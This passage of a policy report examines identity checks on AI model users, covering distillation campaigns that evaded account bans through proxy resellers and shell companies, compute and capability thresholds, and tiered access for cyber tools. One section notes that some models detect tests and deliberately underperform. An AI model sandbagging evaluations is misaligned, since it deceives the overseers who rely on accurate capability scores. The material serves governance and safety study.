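Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that checks on the use of models have to handle enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software, while Egan and Heim's checks apply to a few large buyers of computing power. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing model use and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. But that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill.

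### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic first disclosed large-scale distillation of its models on February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach.

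Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the three firms used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's investigators found the campaigns by looking at patterns across accounts. A typical prompt looked harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, looked suspicious. The investigators then compared IP addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

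The evidence differed from firm to firm. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in a coordinated rhythm, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the connection harder to see, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

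By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the original three. The numbers of exchanges were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; set up a reseller through a shell company |
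| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account each day, which is enough to stand out. Moonshot's was much less noticeable. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account each day. A per-account limit low enough to catch that would have been too strict for ordinary customers to tolerate.

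Moonshot also sent Claude requests from its own customers. According to Anthropic, these customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot secretly passed their questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. An identity check on the account holder would have revealed nothing about this customer.

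OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller case. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users, an average of about four each, with most of the activity coming in spikes on July 24 and 25. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by July 28. It concluded that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but was not sure that all the operators belonged to one group.

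According to Anthropic, Google published a threat tracker on distillation earlier in the year. A September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists Google's Gemini models among the targets. The advisory names StepFun and five of the seven firms Anthropic named, omitting Xiaomi and SenseTime. It dates the activity back to at least late 2024. In April, a White House memo accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation, ASIS International reported.

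The counts of exchanges come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The government advisory and OpenAI's report make the general pattern hard to doubt, but outsiders cannot check the counts or every attribution.

Distillation is an unusually hard test for identity checks because the people behind it have money, staff and a commercial reason to keep going. They need thousands of accounts, whereas a lone criminal who wants help with one attack needs only one. The campaigns show how an organised group can evade account controls, but not how many less capable people give up when asked for a passport.

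### Resellers, clouds and subsidiaries

Only a reseller can tell who its customers are, and it may not have asked.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied part of this market by searching the code behind academic papers. They found 17 services that use their own credentials to sell indirect access to leading models in places where the developer does not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four had closed by the time of writing.

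Demand for these services is not mostly criminal. Many of the papers came from China and other places where researchers could not buy access directly, and 116 of the papers had passed peer review. A strict check by the developer would shut out such researchers along with the distillers.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections sold by three of the services, using a technique meant to identify a model from its answers. Almost 46 percent failed, so some customers were probably not getting the model they paid for. That makes any estimate of how much restricted capability leaks through resellers less reliable.

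Distillers can also get Claude's outputs without using Claude themselves, because some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to harvest conversations.

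Legitimate partners create a milder version of the same problem. Large cloud companies sell access to Claude and GPT models through their own accounts and billing. In February, Anthropic found that proxy networks spread their traffic across its own API and outside cloud platforms, so neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies saw the full pattern. According to the US agencies' advisory, some aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, automatically obscure data about the user. OpenAI worked with outside providers to shut down accounts in the July campaign. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI next plans to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own services.

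A customer can pass every check honestly and still be one the US government would rather exclude. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services. AI companies can know who such a customer is and still disagree about whether to serve it. Google allowed such sales under terms that forbid distillation, and OpenAI allowed some Chinese-owned customers where it thought it could enforce its protections. Anthropic refuses such subsidiaries.

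The Atlantic Council wants the government to extend "Know Your Vendor" duties and disclosure of beneficial owners to every reseller and large customer in the chain. It also wants regulators to track directors and owners as they move between companies. The idea comes from its research on spyware sellers, who regularly set up subsidiaries abroad to get around restrictions at home. For example, the Israeli company QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales.

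These duties would help most with resellers that want to stay in business legally. A cloud company would have to ask its customers the same questions the developer asks, and the developer could drop a reseller that refused. An ownership check might have exposed MiniMax's shell company, if the registry was accurate or the owners told the truth. The duties would do much less about services that already rely on false identities and stolen credentials, because their operators would lie to the next company in the chain too. The proposal also needs other countries to take part, as the Atlantic Council acknowledges, or resellers will register in countries that don't require these checks.

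### How many honest people a check refuses

Even an accurate check turns away many honest people if nearly all applicants are honest. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for access to a model and 100 of them are malicious. If vetting catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the honest ones, it stops 90 malicious people and admits 10. It also refuses 19,998 honest people.

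Now suppose the company applies the same check only to people who request access to one dangerous ability of the model, and 50 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious. The check stops 45 of them and admits 5. It also refuses 199 of the 9,950 honest applicants.

| Hypothetical case | Everyone who wants the model | Only those who want one dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
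| Malicious applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Malicious applicants stopped | 90 | 45 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 | 5 |
| Honest applicants refused | 19,998 | 199 |
| Honest people refused for each malicious one stopped | About 222 | About 4 |
| Malicious share of all refusals | About 0.4% | About 18% |

Far fewer honest people are refused because the group is smaller, but the ratio improves because a higher share of applicants are malicious, one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. If the group of 10,000 had contained only one malicious person, the check would still have refused about 200 honest people, with a 90 percent chance of catching the malicious one. A narrow gate therefore works best around an ability that attackers want more than other people do.

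Mistakes are also easier to correct when there are fewer refusals. A small team could reread all 244 refusals in the second case and phone some of the applicants' employers, but it could not do that for the 20,088 in the first.

The example assumes that everyone applies once. If malicious applicants could return under new identities, with the same 10 percent chance of passing each time, about 27 percent would get in within three attempts and 65 percent within ten. Rules like OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person are meant to prevent such repeat attempts. How well they work depends on how reliably the check recognises a false document or a face it has seen before.

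Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, powerful models that it did not offer to the general public. This is consistent with the case for limiting access to small groups, since vetting may have kept distillers out. But distillers may also have had no need to try while they could extract so much from the public models, or Anthropic may have missed their attempts.

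### Deterrence, bans and investigations

Supporters of KYC accept that the checks won't catch everyone, but argue that they make misuse harder and riskier even for people who pass them. A user who has handed over a passport may decide against misusing the model. A ban lasts longer if the user can't easily open another account, and investigators have a name to start from.

A monitor that tracks each user's requests over time may detect a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests, but only if those requests can be linked to the same user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence of this kind and assumes that the provider can link an attacker's activity to a stable account. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to obtain, which would make the monitor more useful. On this view, checking identity documents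 can help by supporting monitoring, even if the check stops no one by itself.

The distillation campaigns show that bans are weak when new accounts are easy to get. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In describing the campaigns, Anthropic did not say how many of the false accounts had passed a document check. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the checks failed or covered too few accounts.

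The timing of the campaigns doesn't show whether the checks stop misuse either. The three disclosed in February came before Anthropic started its checks in April. Alibaba's ran from May to July and was about nine times as large as those three combined. But Anthropic was checking only selected accounts, so it may never have requested a document for most of Alibaba's.

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) that new methods, not limited to identity checks, have since cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Most of the new defences protect Claude's reasoning. They restrict how it can move between conversations and accounts, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic also bans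 persistent abusers, caps their use and charges them for blocked requests.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Some bans came less than two hours after a distillation campaign started. But these results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company does not know how long the defences will work against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic used several measures together, so nobody can tell from the total how much identity verification contributed.

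The US agencies' advice supports the same conclusion. The three actions they ask AI companies to take first are to detect abnormal behaviour, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with cloud companies and aggregators, with no mention of document checks among them. They recommend watching for signs such as a single subscription with far more use than one person could generate, which would reveal a shared account even if its owner had passed every check.

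Investigators have also identified users without checking their passports. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. A verified name could speed up such work, especially when there is one suspect and little traffic to analyse, but it could also lead investigators to the wrong person if the criminal had used someone else's document.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because people who give up leave almost no trace. A company could still learn a lot by introducing checks for randomly chosen groups of accounts first and comparing the misuse it later detects in each group. It could hire testers to apply under invented identities to measure how often false applicants get through. It could also publish how many users it checks, how many honest users fail, and what share of banned accounts had passed the checks.

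## How could a capability threshold decide which models are covered?

A KYC rule has to specify which models it covers, because few people would want identity checks for simple tools such as spelling correctors. The most direct trigger is a capability threshold, where evaluators test what a model can do and the duties apply if it reaches a set level. But testing is slow and uncertain, so most laws and bills use something easier to measure, usually the amount of computation used in training. The most practical designs require evaluators to test models trained with more than a set amount of computation, then apply the rule only to those that reach the capability threshold.

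### Training compute

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and several American texts use 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives several reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Very large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not cover universities and small companies. More computation also tends to make a model more capable, though sometimes in sudden jumps.

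The computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, which was part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Biden's 2023 order tried to account for small specialised models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

A rule must also define what counts as training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its 10^26 threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). No training threshold counts the computation a model uses while it answers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a finished model's performance by using more computation at that stage.

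### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs C operations today will need C / r^t operations in t years.

If r is 3, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A model with that ability would then be far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

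The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to an ability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
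| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | About 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by weighting some levels of ability more heavily than others. Threefold is therefore a cautious assumption.

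The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for people with small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few innovations that save more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, someone who trains on a small cluster gains less than the average rate suggests. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

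Distillation makes the drift faster. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. The companies that copied Claude's answers could similarly give a model below the threshold some of the abilities of one above it.

The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A developer that uses 2 × 10^24 operations today and keeps pace with that growth will use 5 × 10^25 in two years, which is over the EU's threshold, even if its models are still far behind the leaders. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while it misses methods that use less compute to reach the ability that caused concern.

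A regulator could lower the threshold as training a model with the dangerous ability takes less computation. At the threefold rate, it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. After two years, the threshold would cover GPT-4, even though that 2023 model would lack the ability in question. Lowering the threshold would eventually stop helping. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

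Somebody also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new Act. In California, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, and the state's technology department now recommends changes to the legislature each year, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. That gives elected politicians more control, but an annual report followed by a new bill could easily take more than 12 months. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in that time.

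### The size of the developer

Most of SB 53's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version set this figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it after opponents objected.

The advantage of a revenue threshold is that it covers large companies, which can afford compliance staff. A small firm might have to abandon a product if it had to check every customer. But revenue is weak evidence of danger. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model and stay below California's figure. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in Congress, suits such companies better because it sets a much lower revenue figure and adds a test of AI spending. It still wouldn't cover a firm with no sales at all.

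Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will train their models with just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay below the revenue threshold. Some bank customers similarly split up cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold.

For a KYC rule, company size is also a poor way to decide whether anybody checks the users of a dangerous model, because the company that deals with those users may be a small host selling access to someone else's very capable model. A size test could reasonably decide how much paperwork a company must do or how long it has to prepare.

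### A regulator's list

A regulator could instead publish a list of covered models by name. Companies would know which models were covered, and the regulator could include a small specialised model that any general formula would miss.

The EU already has part of this system. Its compute threshold creates a presumption that the Commission or the developer can rebut with evidence. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

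A list of covered models would go out of date quickly, because developers release new versions every few weeks and, with open-weight models, thousands of people can publish altered copies under new names. The list would need a rule that models derived from a listed model also count as listed until someone shows they lack the dangerous ability, and another rule for models awaiting a decision.

Naming individual products also gives officials more room for favouritism than a formula does. A government could list a model from a company it disliked and leave out a similar model from a company it favoured. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make that harder, though each would slow the process.

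### A threshold relative to the best open-weight model

All these triggers depend only on the model or its developer, whereas a relative threshold depends on whether the model offers anything that people cannot already download.

The United States wrote such a threshold into a regulation in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. It restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

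The Bureau would have refused most licences. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could have used an exemption if they met security conditions. The rule controlled who could hold a model's weights and placed no new restrictions on people who used the model through an app or an API.

The Bureau left out all open-weight models. It knew of none trained on more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also decided that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could use open weights to study safety and cyber defence, and small companies had built leading translation tools on them.

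Because open models were exempt, the rule also exempted any closed model whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

Suppose matching the best open-weight model takes 4 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations would be exempt even though it is over the basic threshold, but one trained on 5 × 10^26 would need a licence. If someone then released open weights that took 6 × 10^26 operations to match, the model trained on 5 × 10^26 would become exempt too.

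Checking a customer's passport achieves little if the customer can get the same help from an open model on a laptop. A threshold set relative to open models would keep companies from spending money on such checks, and it would move automatically as open models improved.

It also has serious problems. One release anywhere in the world would raise the threshold for everyone, so a foreign developer could in effect change an American rule. The number of operations needed to match a model depends on whose training methods the regulator assumes, because efficient developers need far fewer than others. A general benchmark score can also mislead, because an open-weight model might score highest in mathematics but poorly in virology. A regulator could reduce this last problem by comparing models separately in each dangerous field.

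A free alternative may also be less useful to a criminal than it looks, because anyone without the hardware to run a large model would have to rent servers or go through a host. A relative threshold should therefore consider what an attacker could run, not only what they could download.

The diffusion rule was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners, but it does not object to the relative threshold.

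### How the companies define dangerous capability

The most detailed capability thresholds come from the developers. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of these used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI uses two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Anthropic uses numbered levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but a model can reach one without being "Critical"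 in OpenAI's sense.

The table summarises METR's account of the weapons thresholds as of December 2025. The cyber thresholds are as of January 2026 and come from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies.

| Level | Weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training to make a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
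| OpenAI Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such weapons | Separate cyber threshold: significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
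| Anthropic CBRN-4 | Substantially helps a state weapons programme with moderate resources and expert teams | No separate higher level listed |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The definitions overlap, but a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, partly because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold requires more help than other publicly available research or tools provide. That baseline changes as public tools improve, so a strong new open-weight model could raise Amazon's threshold but would leave the other two baselines unchanged.

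Most of the cyber thresholds also focus on attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these thresholds generally do not address expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage. A KYC rule that copied these definitions might not cover a model that was useless to beginners but saved a state hacking team months of work.

Existing laws mostly leave the wording of capability thresholds to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. A KYC statute would have to be more specific to impose the same duty on competing companies.

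### From a definition to a decision

Suppose a regulator wants to require customer checks for any model that could help an unskilled person break into a well-defended company network. Evaluators could test each model for this ability.

1. They define the harm. They describe the attacker, the target and the sequence of steps, and work out where an unskilled attacker usually gets stuck.
2. They choose tests for those steps. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into an isolated system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more realistic, because it simulates a whole network and the model has to move from machine to machine.
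3. They draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They test it before the developer adds safeguards, give it hacking tools and try different instructions. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the model refused or lacked a tool any attacker would have.
4. They compare the result with a baseline. In a controlled trial, they randomly give some beginners the model and others only a search engine.
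5. They add a safety margin, so that the duties start before the model reaches the level that worries them.
6. They decide on the basis of all the evidence, because a single test rarely settles the matter.

The margin matters because a trial can underestimate a model's effect. Suppose 8 of 100 beginners with a search engine break into the network, compared with 27 of 100 who also have the model. The measured increase of 19 percentage points is below a threshold of 25, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from about 9 to 29 points. With a margin of 10 points, the duties would start at a measured effect of 15, and the rule would cover this model.

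The Frontier Model Forum says nobody yet knows which combination of test results should count as crossing a cyber threshold. Companies use words such as "significant" and "meaningful" without agreeing on a number. A statute could set a number, such as the 25 points in the example, but choosing it would still be a political judgement about how much risk to accept.

### How tests can mislead

Capability tests become less informative over time. When models score close to full marks, a test can no longer show which is more capable, a problem called saturation. A model's training data may also include the questions or published solutions, in which case its score exaggerates its skill. Evaluators can write new tests and keep them private, but good ones take time to build. In the meantime, a regulator could decide that a saturated test does not rule out the ability, and cover the model until a harder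 test does. The burden of delay would then fall on the developer, which has the most to gain from a better test.

Realistic tests have limits too. Cyber ranges often lack human defenders, so a model that succeeds in one may fail against an organization whose security staff respond. Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model freely, can reveal what a fixed test would miss, but the results are harder to compare between companies.

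A model can also gain abilities after the test if its developer connects it to new tools or lets it work for longer, or if a customer fine-tunes it on specialised data. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing before safeguards are applied, after they are applied, and as close as possible to release. A KYC rule could add new tests after major upgrades and at regular intervals. The safety margin also leaves room for some later improvement.

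A rule also has to define when a modified model counts as a new one. California's vetoed SB 1047 set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The diffusion rule would have let people train published weights further using up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open-weight model if that was higher. Both limits would have exempted ordinary customisation. But a small amount of training on dangerous material could matter more than a large amount on legal documents, so a capability rule should also allow for retesting when the new data is concerning.

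Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability. Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to recognise as tests because they set an explicit objective in an artificial setting. Evaluators can disguise the test as ordinary work and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. They can also train the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps in a way that suggests it was underperforming. None of these methods guarantees that a score reflects the model's full ability, so a low score should count for less if the model seems to recognise tests.

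A capability threshold also requires someone to assess whether a model meets it. Under SB 53, companies assess their own models and the state tries to verify what they report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. But a company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a release or turn customers away, so it has a reason to interpret borderline results in its own favor. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews and approves the descriptions of each threat.

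Outside testing is the natural way to determine whether a model meets the threshold. In 2024, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended standard testing methods and independent or government audits of certain closed models. An outside evaluator needs deep access to the model, including a version without safeguards, or it will only repeat the company's tests with less information. It also needs income that does not depend on pleasing the developer. Government laboratories avoid this commercial conflict but may face political pressure and struggle to hire specialists.

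A secret threshold makes it harder to check which models are covered. The US government's June 2026 order relied on a classified threshold. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but decided not to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

Officials have some reason to keep tests and cut-offs secret. A detailed biology test could show an attacker which steps are hardest, and a developer could train its model to score just below a published cut-off. But customers who lose access deserve to know which kind of model ability led to the restriction, and a company cannot contest a decision without knowing the standard. A government could publish the definition of the harm, the type of tests and its reasons, but keep the questions secret and let evaluators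 with security clearance check them.

### Compute first, tests second

Testing every new model thoroughly would be prohibitively expensive. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want regulators to look more closely at models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and to have a procedure for updating that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar process for cyber risk. Developers would first check how much compute a model used, then compare the model with a reference model to see whether its general ability had materially changed.

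For a KYC rule, the filter could be set at 10^25 training operations, well below the point at which evaluators expect a dangerous ability to appear. Models above it would be tested, and only those that crossed a capability threshold would require user identification. The filter could still become outdated, but that would do less damage than if it alone decided which models were covered. If it included too many models, the extra ones would be tested but would not require customer checks.

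The more serious mistake is for the filter to miss a dangerous model. To reduce that risk, a regulator could also require tests when a smaller model scores unusually well on public benchmarks, or when its developer trained it on specialised biological data or on the answers of a covered model (distillation). Developers may hide distillation, but an unusually high benchmark score is hard to hide once a model is public. The regulator should also be able to order a test when it has other evidence that a model may be dangerous.

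A developer knows its compute budget months before release, so it can use a compute threshold to plan for testing. The final decision on coverage then depends on what the model can do, which is the reason for checking users.

### Can one threshold serve open and closed models?

The same tests can measure the abilities of open and closed models, but models with equal scores may not be equally risky. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses after release. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies people have downloaded.

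Evaluators should judge a closed model's risk with its safeguards on, after trying hard to defeat them, and an open-weight model's risk as if someone had already removed its safeguards. For example, a model that can help a beginner attack a company network but refuses almost every such request might be acceptable to release as a closed service. If people could download the same model, anyone willing to spend some effort removing the refusals would have its full ability.

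Customer checks are themselves a safeguard, which complicates a threshold for KYC. If a regulator judged a closed model only with every safeguard on, the model could fall below the threshold because of the company's customer checks, and the company could then argue that no rule should require them. Basing coverage on the model's ability without safeguards avoids this. The regulator can then consider how well the safeguards work when deciding how strict the checks need to be, a choice that depends on the access conditions attached to each level.

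Some services fall between open and closed models. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model may be able to weaken its refusals, so evaluators should test what a customer could achieve that way. When a host runs an open-weight model, the host's filters and user checks protect only its own service. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, its safeguards would offer little more protection than those of an open model, so the assessment should also cover the strength of the developer's security.

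Open-weight models also need a wider safety margin. A developer that finds a new danger in a closed model can tighten access the same day, whereas the danger in an open-weight model remains for as long as people keep the files. Tests before release therefore have to allow for years of better tools and further fine-tuning by other people. Tests of closed models can give some warning, and the NTIA treats the most advanced closed models as an early indicator of what open-weight models will later be able to do. The amount of warning depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

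## How could checks grow stricter as capability rises?

A supplier can let anyone use a model for ordinary work and ask for more evidence only from customers who want its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for cybersecurity and biology. Their strictest checks apply to customers who want a model with its safeguards loosened. The public can often use the same model, or a closely related one, with the safeguards on.

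### Promote, manage or deny

"Differential access" means giving people who defend computer systems better AI tools than attackers can get. Its supporters point out that refusals aimed at criminals also stop honest defenders, while a determined attacker may steal a model, build one or use a slightly weaker open-weight model. They propose three approaches, with stricter ones for models that have more dangerous abilities.

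The mildest approach is to promote access. The supplier may publish the model openly, or offer discounts and early versions to organisations that need protection. It requires little or nothing of ordinary users. This approach suits models with modest abilities, or with stronger abilities that people can already get from a free model.

For riskier abilities, the supplier sorts users into access tiers. The maker of a major operating system might get a model with very few safeguards. A smaller security firm might get one that will write a test exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) but won't plan a full attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the usual safeguards. Users in the upper tiers have to prove who they are, show that they can keep the tool secure, and accept monitoring.

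The strictest approach is to deny access by default to abilities that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state's hackers, or let attackers exploit flaws faster than software companies can fix them. The supplier may still admit a few defenders after investigating them thoroughly, perhaps only on its own secure systems. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments use the model.

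A supplier can decide which approach fits by comparing the model's skills with those of human professionals. A scale from the UK AI Security Institute runs from no skill (0) through a practitioner with several years' experience (3) to a well-resourced state (6). The supplier should use the model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of hacking and 5 at another counts as a 5.

The supplier also has to judge the user. It would consider how much damage an attack on the organisation could do, and whether its staff could use the tool and protect it from theft. A water company may badly need protection but have nobody who can run such a model safely. The supplier may help it more by letting the firm that maintains its software use the model.

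### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was preparing a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

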